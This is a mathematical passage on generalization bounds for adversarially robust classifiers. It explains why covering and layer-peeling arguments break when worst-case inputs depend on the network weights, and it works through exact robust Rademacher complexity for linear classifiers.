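Contraction uses a limit on how fast the loss changes with the network's output. The bumps suggest a limit on how fast the output changes with the input. Suppose that every h in H has Lipschitz constant at most Λ in the input, measured in the same norm as the perturbations. The adversary can then raise the loss by at most Λε:

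h(x,y) ≤ h̃(x,y) ≤ h(x,y) + Λε

Now take a cover of H at resolution ζ whose members also obey the Lipschitz limit, and let g be the representative of h. From the two inequalities,

h̃(x,y) − g̃(x,y) ≤ h(x,y) + Λε − g(x,y) ≤ |h(x,y) − g(x,y)| + Λε

and the same holds with h and g exchanged. Taking the root mean square over the training points, the distance between h̃ and g̃ is at most ζ + Λε. So a ζ-cover for the ordinary loss gives a (ζ + Λε)-cover for the robust loss, with no new members. This calculation is again our own, though similar steps appear in the literature.

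The resolution never gets below Λε, so Dudley's integral has to stop at some α ≥ Λε. Its leading term, 4α, therefore stays at or above 4Λε however large n becomes.

Part of this loss is due to the use of covers. The two inequalities also give a bound directly. The robust test loss is at most the ordinary test loss plus Λε, and the robust training loss is at least the ordinary training loss, so

robust generalization gap ≤ ordinary generalization gap + Λε

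This improves the constant, but Λε remains, and we can't remove it if we know only Λ and the ordinary losses. To see why, we replace each bump with one that rises from zero at its input with slope Λ, reaches height Λε at the edge of the perturbation set, and then falls back to zero. We space the N possible inputs more than 3ε apart so that no bump reaches another input's perturbation set. As before, the function with bumps beside the unseen inputs has zero ordinary loss, and its robust gap is at least Λε·(1 − n/N), which approaches Λε as N grows.

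For image classifiers, the additional term is usually too large for the bound to be useful. Adversaries are commonly limited to changing each colour value by 8/255. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so the adversary can move it by up to √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, in Euclidean distance. For a loss between 0 and 1, the bound can then be informative only if Λ is below about 0.57. With the ramp loss, Λ is 2/γ times the network's Lipschitz constant, so that constant would have to be below about 0.29γ.

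Tu and colleagues obtain a term of the same kind in another way. They treat the adversary as moving the data distribution, so that the robust loss on the original distribution equals the ordinary loss on the moved one. The moved distribution depends on the network, but it always lies within Wasserstein distance ε of the original. (This distance is the least average distance by which we have to move the data to turn one distribution into the other.) They therefore bound the worst expected loss over all distributions that close, which equals

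min over λ ≥ 0 of ( λε + E[ sup over z' of (h(z') − λ·dist(z, z')) ] )

where z is an example from the original distribution. If h has Lipschitz constant Λ, we can set λ = Λ. The supremum is then at z' = z, and the expression becomes the ordinary expected loss plus Λε. A smaller λ may do better for a particular network and distribution. Their condition is also weaker than a common Lipschitz limit, since it only restricts how fast h can increase away from each point, and the constant may differ between functions and points.

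The term Λε comes from what this argument ignores, and a bound for a class with more structure may not need it. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, study the class of all functions with values between −1 and 1 and Lipschitz constant at most Λ, with the squared loss and Euclidean perturbations. They prove that the robust Rademacher complexity is at most twice the ordinary one for every ε, with no additive term.

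The proof replaces f with two functions, f⁺(x) and f⁻(x), the largest and smallest values of f on B(x). The squared loss is greatest at one of these extremes, so the robust loss of f at x is the larger of the ordinary losses of f⁺ and f⁻. Both functions satisfy the same Lipschitz bound as f, since moving x moves the whole ball with it, so they are already in the class. Taking the larger of the two losses at each training point gives a class whose complexity is at most the sum of the complexities of the two original loss classes, hence the factor 2.

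This does not contradict the bump examples, because the class of all Lipschitz functions is much richer than the bump class. Its members can take many different patterns of values at well-separated training inputs, so its ordinary complexity is already large, too large to be of much use in high dimensions. More and colleagues bound the log-size of its covers by a constant times ((1 + ΛD)/ζ)^d, where D is the diameter of the input space. For d > 2, Dudley's integral turns this into a rate of n^(−1/d). With d = 3,072 and n = 50,000, this factor is 0.996, so the whole training set improves the bound by less than half a percent.

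A class of networks with a fixed architecture is smaller, but f⁺ may lie outside it. For the bump g with ε = 0.1, the function g⁺ rises from 0 to 1 between −0.1 and −0.05, stays at 1 until 0.15, and falls back to 0 by 0.2. This function has four corners, so a ReLU network with one input and one hidden layer of three units cannot represent it, since such a network has at most three corners.

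## The worst-case input changes with the weights

In the standard covering proof, a network and its representative receive the same inputs. With the robust loss they generally don't, because the adversary chooses the worst-case input x* after seeing the network. This input depends on the training input x, the label y and the weights of every layer. In *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, Xiao and colleagues write it as x*(W_L, …, W₁) and describe the training sample as network-dependent. A tiny change in the weights can make x* jump from one side of the perturbation set to the other.

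### Linear classifiers

For a linear classifier we can write x* down. Let f(x) = w·x, with labels y = ±1 and a loss that decreases in y·f(x). As before, the adversary makes y(w·x') as small as possible. If B(x) is a cube, the best choice is to move every coordinate by ε in the direction that lowers its own term:

x* = x − εy·sign(w)

Here sign(w) replaces each weight with +1 or −1. The term for coordinate j falls by ε|wⱼ|, and adding up these reductions gives the smallest value of y(w·x') over B(x), which we will call the robust margin:

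robust margin = y(w·x) − ε·(sum of the |wⱼ|)

When x = (1, 0), y = +1 and ε = 0.1, the worst-case input is (0.9, −0.1) for the weight vector (1, 0.01) and (0.9, 0.1) for (1, −0.01). The weights are 0.02 apart, but the worst-case inputs are 0.2 apart. Replacing 0.01 with a smaller positive number brings the weights closer together but doesn't change the worst-case inputs, so x* is not a continuous function of the weights.

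The robust margin is 1 − 0.1 × 1.01 = 0.899 for both weight vectors. (If the second coordinate of x is not 0, the robust margins differ by 0.02·|x₂|, as do the ordinary margins.) The worst-case input x* jumps because the second weight is almost zero, so it hardly matters whether the adversary moves the second coordinate up or down. At w = (1, 0) the two choices are exactly tied. Typically, x* jumps when two distant points of B(x) are tied for the worst loss, and the loss stays continuous because they are tied.

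The shape of the perturbation set affects where the jumps occur. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, give the robust margin for a family of perturbation norms as y(w·x) − ε‖w‖. Here ‖w‖ is the dual norm, the largest value of w·s over all s with perturbation norm at most 1. For a cube, this is the sum of the absolute weights, as above. For a round ball, it is the Euclidean length of w, and x* = x − εy·w/‖w‖. The change in w from (1, 0.01) to (1, −0.01) then moves x* by 0.002, but an equally small change from (0.01, 0) to (−0.01, 0) moves x* across the whole ball, a distance of 0.2.

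### Networks with a hidden layer

For a linear classifier, the shift from x to x* is the same for all training examples with the same label. In a ReLU network it also depends on x, because different inputs activate different units. Consider a network with one hidden layer,

f(x) = Σ uⱼ·ReLU(wⱼ·x)

where wⱼ holds the weights into hidden unit j and uⱼ is its output weight. As long as the same units stay active, this network is linear, with weight vector v equal to the sum of uⱼwⱼ over the active units. Awasthi and colleagues show that x* follows the linear formula with v in place of w. For label +1 and Euclidean perturbations,

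x* = x − ε·v/‖v‖

provided that x has length at least ε and that no unit is exactly at the edge of activation at x*. (In that case the formula has an extra term.) For example, let the two hidden units simply read off the two coordinates of x = (1, 1), and let ε = 0.1. With output weights (3, 4), both units are active and x* = (0.94, 0.92). With output weights (4, 3), x* = (0.92, 0.94). The output layer therefore affects x*, although in this example it does so smoothly.

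The formula is of limited use because v depends on which units are active at x*, and we can't tell which those are without knowing x*. Yin and colleagues point out that even with one hidden layer, computing the robust loss means maximizing a non-concave function, which may have several peaks. When two peaks are nearly equal in height, a small change in the output weights can make x* jump from one to the other.

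The smallest example has one input and two hidden units:

f(t) = w₁·ReLU(t) + w₂·ReLU(−t)

Let the training input be 0 with label 0, let the loss be |f(t)|, and let ε = 1, so the adversary can choose any t between −1 and 1. We change only the output weights:

| Output weights | Loss at −1 | Loss at +1 | x* | Hidden features at x* | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1.01) | 1.01 | 1 | −1 | (0, 1) | 1.01 |
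| (1.01, 1) | 1 | 1.01 | +1 | (1, 0) | 1.01 |

The output weights move by 0.014, x* moves by 2, and the hidden features at x* move by √2 (about 1.41), but the robust loss does not change.

The first layer has the same weights in both rows, but its input changes from −1 to +1. Changing a later layer has changed the input to an earlier one, which couldn't happen without an adversary.

In this example, such ties affect only training inputs between about −0.005 and 0.005. At x = 2, for instance, the adversary chooses t = 3 for both sets of output weights. If few of the n training examples are near a tie, the jumps contribute little to an average over the sample. But a standard covering proof has to work for every training set, including one whose inputs all lie in that small interval.

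### Comparing two networks at two different inputs

To cover the robust losses, we need to show that two networks with similar weights have similar robust losses. Let h₁ and h₂ be the ordinary losses of the two networks, and let x₁* and x₂* be their worst-case inputs for the same training example (x, y). We must then bound the difference h₁(x₁*) − h₂(x₂*), where we omit the label y because it is the same in both terms. Both the network and the input change between the two terms.

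The obvious approach is to change one at a time:

|h₁(x₁*) − h₂(x₂*)| ≤ |h₁(x₁*) − h₂(x₁*)| + |h₂(x₁*) − h₂(x₂*)|

The first term on the right compares two networks at one input, and a finer cover can make it smaller. The second compares one network at two inputs. If we know only that h₂ has Lipschitz constant Λ in the input, we can only bound this term by Λ times the distance between x₁* and x₂*, which may be as large as 2ε. In the ReLU example, the bound on the second term is 1.01 × 2 = 2.02, although the two robust losses are equal. Bringing the weights closer together doesn't help, because the distance between x₁* and x₂* stays the same.

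The same thing happens in the error recursion. In the earlier example with three layers of spectral norm 2, the errors were at most 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 when both networks received the same inputs. Suppose there is one training example and ε = 0.1, so the two networks' worst-case inputs can be 0.2 apart. The recursion then starts from Δ₁ = 0.2 and gives error bounds of 0.5, 1.1 and 2.3. Even if we cover every layer at resolution 0.001, the final bound stays above 2Λε = 1.6 (with Λ = 8), which is twice the constant left over in the Lipschitz argument.

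Matrix covering also has a problem when the worst-case inputs depend on W. *Bridging the Gap* (Xiao et al.) writes these inputs as a matrix that is a function of W and notes that it is unclear how to cover the products of W with this matrix. Maurey's lemma relies on WX being linear in W, so that a mixture of weight matrices produces the same mixture of outputs. This is no longer true when X depends on W, so the lemma's error bound no longer follows. For example, with x = (1, 1), y = +1 and perturbations in a Euclidean ball of radius ε = 0.1, the weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have robust margin 0.9, but their average, (½, ½), has robust margin 1 − 0.1 × 0.707, or about 0.929.

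### The intermediate adversarial example

It turns out that we never need to compare the networks at two different inputs. In *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, Xiao and colleagues prove that one of the two worst-case inputs is always enough, and they call it the intermediate adversarial example. For any two networks whose worst-case inputs exist, there is a point x̄ in B(x), equal to x₁* or x₂*, such that

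|h̃₁(x) − h̃₂(x)| ≤ |h₁(x̄) − h₂(x̄)|

The left side is the difference between the robust losses. The right side contains no maximum, and both networks receive the same input. The proof has two cases:

- **The first network has the larger robust loss, or they are equal.** Choose x̄ = x₁*. Since x₂* is the worst input for h₂, the value h₂(x₁*) is at most h₂(x₂*), which is h̃₂(x). Replacing h̃₂(x) with h₂(x₁*) can therefore only increase the difference: 0 ≤ h̃₁(x) − h̃₂(x) ≤ h₁(x₁*) − h₂(x₁*).
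- **The second network has the larger robust loss.** Choose x̄ = x₂*. The same argument with the networks exchanged gives 0 < h̃₂(x) − h̃₁(x) ≤ h₂(x₂*) − h₁(x₂*).

So x̄ is the worst-case input of whichever network has the larger robust loss. At the other network's worst-case input, the two losses may differ by less than the robust losses do. For example, every point of B(x) is a worst-case input for the zero function, including x itself, but at x the zero function and the triangular bump g from the earlier example both have loss 0. The full difference of 1 appears only at the peak of the bump, which is the worst-case input for g.

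The lemma rests on the fact that a maximum changes by no more than the largest change in its terms. For example, the entries of (3, 7, 5) and (6, 4, 5) differ by at most 3, and their maxima, 7 and 6, differ by 1. The robust loss is a maximum with one term for each point of B(x), so if two networks have ordinary losses within ζ of each other everywhere in B(x), their robust losses are also within ζ. By the lemma, we only need to compare the networks at the term that attains the larger maximum. In the two lists, that is the second entry, where the difference is 7 − 4 = 3.

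The lemma doesn't need a formula for x*, and it holds however hard x* is to find, however fast the loss changes with the input, and however far apart x₁* and x₂* are. In the ReLU example the robust losses are tied, so x̄ = x₁* = −1, where the two losses are 1.01 and 1. The lemma therefore bounds the difference between the robust losses by 0.01, whereas the first approach bounds its second term alone by 2.02. For the two linear classifiers on the cube, we apply the lemma to the negated margins. At (0.9, −0.1) the margins are 0.899 and 0.901, so the robust margins differ by at most 0.002. The true difference is 0 in both examples, so the lemma still overestimates it, but by less as the weights get closer.

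We apply the lemma to each of the n training examples separately. The network with the larger robust loss can differ between examples, so some of the points x̄₁, …, x̄ₙ may be worst-case inputs for the first network and others for the second. Taking the root mean square over the examples shows that the empirical distance between the two robust losses is at most the root-mean-square difference between the ordinary losses at these points.

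### The one-dimensional grid with an adversary

We can now redo the covering example with the functions wx, where |w| ≤ M and |x| ≤ B, and let the adversary shift x by up to ε. The class to cover consists of the robust margins, the smallest values of y·w·x' over B(x). Let w and w' be two weights, and let x̄ be their intermediate adversarial example. Then

|difference of the robust margins| ≤ |wx̄ − w'x̄| = |w − w'|·|x̄| ≤ |w − w'|·(B + ε)

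The calculation is the same as without an adversary, except that B + ε replaces B, because x̄ may lie up to ε farther from zero than any training input. Two robust margins are within ζ of each other whenever the weights are within ζ/(B + ε), so M(B + ε)/ζ grid points are enough. For M = 2, B = 3 and ζ = 0.1, the grid needs 60 points without an adversary and 70 with ε = 0.5.

Even this small increase is partly an artefact of the bound. For a single training example at x = −3 with label +1, the robust margin rises from −7 to 5 as w falls from 2 to −2. This interval has length 12, as it does for the ordinary margin, so 60 well-placed points are still enough. The calculation gives 70 because it places x̄ at the end of the perturbation set farthest from zero for every pair of weights, but when w is negative the adversary moves x towards zero.

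The method extends to linear classifiers in more dimensions, and Xiao and colleagues note that it recovers the known upper bounds for them, which earlier work derived from the exact formula for x*. The larger inputs again loosen the bound only slightly. For a CIFAR-10 image with colour values between 0 and 1, the Euclidean length is at most √3072, or about 55.4, and the perturbation of up to 1.74 calculated earlier adds only about 3% to this maximum.

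The grid works for every input because close weights give close outputs at every x̄ in the allowed range, so we can choose the nearest grid point without knowing x̄. The smaller covers from Maurey's lemma work only for one fixed input matrix. *Bridging the Gap* (Xiao et al.) stresses that x̄ depends on the weights in every layer of both networks. One of those networks is the cover element, so the proof has to choose an element that is accurate on inputs that depend on that choice.

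## Why the cover cannot be built one layer at a time

The intermediate adversarial example lets us compare a network with its representative at a single input, but it does not give us a way to build the cover. The standard proof chooses a cover for each layer after the inputs to that layer are fixed. With an adversary, those inputs depend on every weight in the network, including weights in layers not yet covered. This dependence breaks both matrix covering and the induction over layers, which Xiao and colleagues list as two separate challenges in *Bridging the Gap*. It also breaks layer peeling, which does not use covers.

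### Matrix covering when the inputs depend on W

For a fixed X, the products WX form a convex hull, as Maurey's lemma requires. An adversary replaces X with X*(W), the matrix whose columns are the worst-case inputs for W. We must then cover the products W·X*(W), where each W multiplies a different matrix.

One weight and two training examples are enough to show the effect. Let f(x) = wx with |w| ≤ 1, let the inputs be 1 and 2, both with label +1, and let ε = 0.1. Without an adversary, the margins are (w, 2w), which trace a straight segment from (−1, −2) to (1, 2) as w varies. The robust margins are (w − 0.1|w|, 2w − 0.1|w|), which run from (−1.1, −2.1) to the origin, bend there, and continue to (0.9, 1.9). The midpoint of the endpoints, (−0.1, −0.1), is not in the set of robust margins, so the set is not convex and cannot be the linear image of a convex hull.

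Suppose we apply the lemma anyway, using the matrix X*(W) for a given W. We get a sparse W' whose outputs on X*(W) are close to those of W. But W' has its own worst-case inputs, X*(W'), and the lemma doesn't guarantee that the outputs of W and W' are close on those.

For example, take a single training input with 100 coordinates, all equal to 1, with label +1 and Euclidean perturbations of radius ε = 0.5. Let w have 100 weights of 1/100. The adversary's best attack on w lowers every coordinate to 0.95, so the robust margin of w is 0.95. The sparse vector w' = (1, 0, …, 0) also outputs 0.95 on this perturbed input. But the adversary can attack w' by putting the whole perturbation on the first coordinate, which lowers its robust margin to 0.5.

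Using more corner points can help. For example, the average of 25 different coordinates has a robust margin of 0.9. But the lemma allows repeats, and 25 copies of the first coordinate match w just as exactly at w's worst-case input. Accuracy at that input therefore does not distinguish the good choice from the bad one.

For linear classifiers, the robust margin is the ordinary margin minus ε‖w‖ (with the dual norm), and ε‖w‖ is the same for every training example. We can therefore cover the ordinary margins with Maurey's lemma and ‖w‖ with a one-dimensional grid, which adds only a logarithmic term to the log of the cover's size. So products of the form W·X*(W) are not always hard to cover. But this approach depends on the exact formula for the robust margin, and for networks with hidden layers we have no comparable formula that separates the adversary's effect from the product WX.

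### The tree construction on a two-layer network

The ordinary induction gives the inequality

ln N(H, ζ) ≤ Σᵢ sup over W₁, …, Wᵢ₋₁ of ln N({WᵢXᵢ}, ζᵢ)

where Xᵢ is the input to layer i. The supremum runs only over the earlier layers because nothing else affects Xᵢ. In *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, Xiao and colleagues point out that with an adversary Xᵢ also depends on Wᵢ, …, W_L.

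We can find the step that fails by running the tree construction on a small example. This example and the others worked in this section are our own. Let the training input be (2, 2) with label +1, and let the adversary shift each coordinate by up to 1, so both coordinates of x' lie between 1 and 3. Each network has two ReLU hidden units. In network A, the first unit outputs the first coordinate and the second unit outputs the second. In network B, both units output the first coordinate.

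The tree needs an input at its root. We do not yet know the output weights, so we guess that both are positive, in which case (1, 1) is a worst-case input for either network. Both networks then have hidden features (1, 1), and both arrive at the same node of the tree. Next we choose the output weights:

| Network | Output weights | Stored features | Features at x* | Output from stored features | Robust margin |
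|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| B | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| A | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | (1, 3) | 0 | −2 |
| B | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |

The stored features are correct when the output weights are (1, 1). With weights (1, −1), network A computes x₁ − x₂, so its worst-case input is (1, 3) and the stored features are wrong. The choice of second layer made them wrong after the tree had already fixed the first. Network B computes 0 everywhere. The two networks still share a leaf because the tree uses the same features and output for both, but the robust hinge loss is 3 for A and 1 for B. A finer resolution does not separate them, since they agree exactly at the root.

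The same problem occurs with a different root. For example, at the input (1, 3), network A and a network whose units compute x₁ and 3x₁ both have features (1, 3). With output weights (1, 1), they share a leaf, but their robust margins are 2 and 4, respectively.

Starting from the output layer does not help either, because matrix covering needs the features that enter that layer, and the earlier layers produce those features. The correct root for a network is its own X*(W), so different networks need different roots, but the cover has to be complete before we know which network we will look up in it.

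The intermediate adversarial example x̄ doesn't remove this difficulty, because it too depends on all the weights. Xiao and colleagues point out that it changes when the network grows from L−1 to L layers.

### A separate tree for every possible input

Building a separate tree of covers for every matrix of perturbed inputs would mean pooling infinitely many trees. The ordinary proof also pools separate covers, but only finitely many, one for each member of the previous layer's cover.

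The possible worst-case inputs form a continuum, so this time we would pool infinitely many trees. We can bound the sizes of all the trees by the same finite number, because the size depends on the inputs only through their norm. The supremum in the inequality above would also stay finite if we let it run over all perturbed inputs, but it would then bound the size of the largest single cover, and none of these covers is guaranteed to work for all the inputs.

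The cover is still too large even if each example has only a finite number of candidate perturbations. The adversary perturbs each of the n training examples separately, so two candidates per example give 2^n possible input matrices. Pooling one tree for each matrix adds n·ln 2 to the log of the cover's size. The complexity bound from Massart's lemma is then at least √(2 ln 2), or about 1.18, for every n, which is useless for losses between 0 and 1.

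Some classes produce far fewer combinations. For a linear classifier with cube perturbations, the signs of the weights determine all n worst-case inputs together, so there are at most 2^d input matrices. This adds at most d·ln 2 to the log-size, which doesn't grow with n but is still linear in the dimension, and Maurey's lemma was used to avoid that kind of growth. The covers that later work proposes for deep networks therefore have to handle all perturbed inputs together, without a separate tree for each.

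### Layer peeling

Layer peeling bounds the Rademacher complexity of an L-layer class directly by that of an (L−1)-layer class. Xiao and colleagues trace this technique to *Norm-based capacity control in neural networks* by Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015).

Let F_L be the class of L-layer networks with one output whose weight matrices have Frobenius norms at most M₁, …, M_L, and let each activation φ have Lipschitz constant ρ. Write a member as f(x) = W_L φ(g(x)), where g consists of the first L−1 layers. Then

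n·R(F_L) = E sup Σ σᵢ W_L φ(g(xᵢ))

≤ M_L · E sup ‖Σ σᵢ φ(g(xᵢ))‖

≤ 2ρM_L · E sup Σ σᵢ g(xᵢ) = 2ρM_L · n·R(F_{L−1})

The first inequality takes W_L out of the sum, which is possible because the same W_L multiplies every term. The second uses the contraction lemma to remove φ, which introduces a factor of 2 because the norm is large when the sum is large in either direction. In the last line, g has a single output. This is enough for ReLU units because the norm in the second line is largest when one hidden unit gets the whole norm budget of its layer.

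A linear class with inputs of length at most B has complexity at most BM₁/√n. Peeling L−1 layers therefore gives

R(F_L) ≤ (2ρ)^(L−1) · B · M₁M₂⋯M_L / √n

For ten layers, the factor 2^(L−1) is 512. *Size-independent sample complexity of neural networks* (Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir, 2018) reduces this factor to the order of √L, which is about 3.2 at the same depth. The proof starts from the inequality E[Z] ≤ (1/λ)·ln E[exp(λZ)], which holds for any λ > 0, and peels off the layers inside the expectation on the right. Each factor of 2 then multiplies the expectation instead of the exponent, so after the logarithm the factors add only (L−1)·ln 2/λ to the bound. The rest of the bound grows with λ, and choosing λ to balance the two parts leaves a factor of order √L.

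In both versions, the two sides of the recursion have the same training inputs. Now let the adversary choose them. To keep the formulas short, take the loss to be the output f itself, and write xᵢ*(f) for the worst-case input of f near xᵢ. Xiao and colleagues carry out the same steps:

E sup Σ σᵢ · max f(x') = E sup Σ σᵢ W_L φ(g(xᵢ*(f)))

≤ M_L · E sup ‖Σ σᵢ φ(g(xᵢ*(f)))‖

≤ 2ρM_L · E sup Σ σᵢ g(xᵢ*(f))

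The argument stops here because the last sum is not the one in the robust complexity of the (L−1)-layer class, as the next step requires. The robust complexity uses Σ σᵢ g(xᵢ*(g)), which evaluates the (L−1)-layer network g at its own worst-case inputs, whereas our sum evaluates g at the worst-case inputs of the L-layer network f. We have removed W_L as a factor, but xᵢ*(f) still depends on it, so the supremum must still be taken over W_L.

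The difference between the two sums can be large. Let the inner networks g be the functions −f_b where, as before, f_b is 0 at every training input and has a bump of height 1 beside input i if bᵢ = 1. The largest value of −f_b near any training input is 0, so the robust complexity of the inner class is 0. The last layer is f = W_L φ(g), where φ clips its input to between −1 and 1 and W_L is a single number between −1 and 1. With W_L = −1, the dips in −f_b become bumps, and the largest value of f near input i is bᵢ. The robust complexity of the full class is therefore 1/2, but the recursion would bound it by 2 × 0 = 0. The sum at which the argument stopped, divided by n, also has expected supremum 1/2.

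So the missing step is false for some classes. This does not show that it is false for the classes in norm-based bounds, because those contain −g whenever they contain g. If we add the functions f_b to the inner class, its robust complexity becomes 1/2 and the recursion gives a correct bound of 1.

### Random signs and the inner maximum

We might try to avoid the mismatch by treating the perturbed inputs as free parameters. The robust complexity contains the quantity

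sup over f of [ Σ over σᵢ = +1 of max f(x') − Σ over σᵢ = −1 of max f(x') ]

where each maximum is over B(xᵢ). In the first sum, the supremum over f and the maximum over x' both look for large values, so if all signs were positive, we could merge them into one supremum over f and the perturbed inputs together. In the second sum, the minus sign turns the maximum into a minimum, since −max f(x') = min(−f(x')). A supremum over f of a minimum over x' doesn't merge into a single supremum, and in general we cannot exchange the two.

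Replacing each minimum by a maximum gives a valid but loose upper bound. Suppose the class contains only the function f(t) = t, all the training inputs are 0, and ε = 0.1. Every robust loss is 0.1, and the robust complexity is 0 because there is only one function. After the replacement, an example with σᵢ = +1 contributes max t = 0.1 and one with σᵢ = −1 contributes max(−t) = 0.1, so the bound is 0.1 however many examples we have.

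The replacement lets the adversary see the random signs, so the perturbed inputs help fit the noise. For a single function with Lipschitz constant Λ, this can add as much as Λε, the same constant that remained in the Lipschitz argument.

Ordinary peeling works for any perturbed inputs that we fix before drawing the random signs. If they have length at most B + ε, we get the usual bound with B + ε in place of B. But we take the supremum over f after drawing the signs, and the worst-case inputs depend on f, so they can depend on the signs too. The usual bound does not cover such inputs, because it averages over the signs with the inputs held fixed.

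### How much the failure rules out

The two papers from 2018 describe a different difficulty, which is that the maximization is non-concave. Yin and colleagues point to this, and Khim and Loh cite Madry and colleagues for it. The problem is mainly computational, and a proof can sometimes ignore it, as in the lemma on intermediate adversarial examples. Conversely, even for a linear classifier, where x* is easy to compute, the set of robust margins is bent.

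In *Bridging the Gap*, Xiao and colleagues credit Yin and colleagues with first highlighting the problems with matrix covering and with the induction. Yin and colleagues' 2018 paper does not explain either problem. It replaces the non-concave maximum with a substitute loss, to which it can apply the bound of Bartlett and colleagues. Khim and Loh also replace the loss, and then use layer peeling. They mention a covering analysis of their substitute loss as possible future work, and suggest that covers might improve the dependence on the number of classes but add terms that depend on the depth.

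None of this proves that layerwise covers are impossible. Xiao and colleagues conclude only that the usual recursion "does not directly go through". *Bridging the Gap* uses the stronger word "infeasible" for the inductive construction but later proposes a different kind of layerwise cover, so the word can only apply to covers fitted to one fixed input matrix.

The known lower bound is also compatible with a layerwise proof. For ReLU networks whose spectral norms have product at most r, and for cube perturbations, Yin and colleagues prove that the robust complexity is at least a constant times

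r·( ‖X‖/n + ε√(d/n) )

The first term is the lower bound for the ordinary loss. The second is what we would get from inputs of length ε√d, the Euclidean length of the largest perturbation in the cube. This result does not rule out a robust bound of the same form as the ordinary one, with the inputs lengthened by ε√d.

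## Removing the maximum: exact solutions and substitute losses

The difficulties with covering and peeling all come from the maximum inside the robust loss. The ordinary tools would work again if we could replace the maximum with an explicit formula or a function that is easier to analyse. For linear classifiers, such a formula exists and settles the question almost completely. For deep networks, the early papers used a substitute loss with no inner maximum, so they proved bounds for a different quantity.

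### Linear classifiers

We measure perturbations in the ℓp norm, (Σ|xⱼ|^p)^(1/p). This is the sum of the absolute values for p = 1 and the Euclidean length for p = 2. For p = ∞, the norm is defined as the largest absolute value, so the perturbation set is a cube. We assume the weights w have ℓr norm at most M, where r may differ from p.

Because the robust margin is y(w·x) − ε‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is now the dual norm of the perturbations, the robust Rademacher complexity is

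R̃ = (1/n) · E sup over w of [ w·u − εv‖w‖ ], with u = Σ σᵢyᵢxᵢ and v = Σ σᵢ

The adversary affects only the second term. Since v is a sum of n random signs, which mostly cancel, its typical size is √n. When v is positive, the second term is largest at w = 0. When v is negative, it is largest at the weight vector with the largest dual norm. That norm is M·D, where

D = max(1, d^(1 − 1/p − 1/r))

Writing R for the ordinary complexity of the same class, Awasthi and colleagues prove that

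max( R, εMD/(2√2·√n) ) ≤ R̃ ≤ R + εMD/(2√n)

Yin and colleagues had proved the case p = ∞, with slightly different constants.

The proof of the lower bound uses symmetry. Flipping all the random signs replaces u and v with −u and −v, and the weight ball contains −w whenever it contains w, so the four expressions ±w·u ± εv‖w‖ all have the same expected supremum. We can average two of them so that the penalties cancel, leaving w·u, whose expected supremum is R, or so that the w·u terms cancel, leaving only the penalty. Averaging can't increase the expected supremum, so R and the expected supremum of the penalty are both lower bounds on R̃.

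The upper bound is at most 1 + √2, or about 2.4, times the lower bound. No better cover could improve it by more than that, so this part of the cost of robustness is real. Its size depends on D:

| Perturbations | Weights bounded in ℓ1 | Weights bounded in ℓ2 | Weights bounded in ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | 1 | 1 | √d |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | √d | d |

The dimension drops out whenever 1/p + 1/r ≥ 1. For cube perturbations this happens only with ℓ1-bounded weights, so Yin and colleagues suggest that ℓ1 penalties may improve robust generalization. However, a bound of M on the ℓ1 norm allows fewer classifiers than the same bound on the ℓ2 norm. A weight vector with d equal entries of 1/√d has ℓ2 norm 1 but ℓ1 norm √d. If the problem requires such a classifier, M has to be √d, which reintroduces the dimension. The ℓ1 constraint helps when a classifier with only a few large weights is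 good enough.

How much √d matters also depends on the inputs. For CIFAR-10 images and ε = 8/255, we found that ε√d is only about 3% of the maximum input length B, so the adversary adds little to the usual bound, MB/√n.

The effect is easier to see if the inputs' Euclidean length stays fixed as d grows. Yin and colleagues made three versions of the MNIST digit images, with 196, 784 and 3,136 pixels, and scaled the pixel values to keep each image's length the same. When they adversarially trained linear classifiers on 1,000 images at a time, the robust generalization gap increased with the number of pixels. In a separate experiment, an ℓ1 penalty reduced the gap.

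The exact formula also helps with training. Khim and Loh insert it into the hinge loss, which gives max(0, 1 − y(w·x) + ε‖w‖). This is a convex function of w, so an optimizer can find the best robust linear classifier efficiently. They also bound the robust test loss by the ordinary training loss plus

ε‖w‖ · (share of training examples with positive robust hinge loss)

and terms of order 1/√n. Here ‖w‖ is the Lipschitz constant of the classifier, so this is the constant Λε from the Lipschitz argument, but only the examples that the adversary can push below margin 1 contribute to it.

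### When accuracy on the whole ball is wasteful

The lemma on intermediate adversarial examples suggests using a cover whose members are accurate at every point of every perturbation set. Such a cover suffices for the robust loss, but the linear case shows that it can be far larger than necessary. The derivation below is our own.

Take the Euclidean norm for both the perturbations and the weights, so that D = 1, and let the inputs have length at most B. The two-part cover described earlier uses Maurey's lemma for the ordinary margins and a one-dimensional grid for ‖w‖. To approximate the robust margins to within ζ, we can cover the ordinary margins at resolution ζ/2 and allow an error of ζ/(2ε) in ‖w‖. The grid then needs about Mε/ζ points, so

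ln N ≤ ⌈4M²B²/ζ²⌉ · ln(2d) + ln⌈Mε/ζ⌉

The second term is all that the adversary adds.

Now suppose the representatives must be accurate to within ζ on the whole ball. The outputs of w and a representative c at x' differ by (w − c)·x'. Some x' in the ball makes this difference at least ε‖w − c‖ in size, so every w must have a representative within distance ζ/ε. Balls of radius ζ/ε around the representatives must then cover the d-dimensional ball of radius M. Comparing volumes, this takes at least (Mε/ζ)^d balls, so the log-size is at least d·ln(Mε/ζ).

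For M = B = 1, ε = 0.1, ζ = 0.05 and d = 1,000,000, the first cover has log-size at most about 23,200, of which the adversary contributes 0.7. The whole-ball cover has log-size at least 693,000. At this resolution, the saving requires d to be large compared with (B/ε)². The two formulas do not show a saving for d = 3,072.

The exact solution adds εM/(2√n) to the ordinary complexity. Dudley's integral with the whole-ball cover gives a term at least of order εM√(d/n) when n is larger than d, which is larger by a factor of √d.

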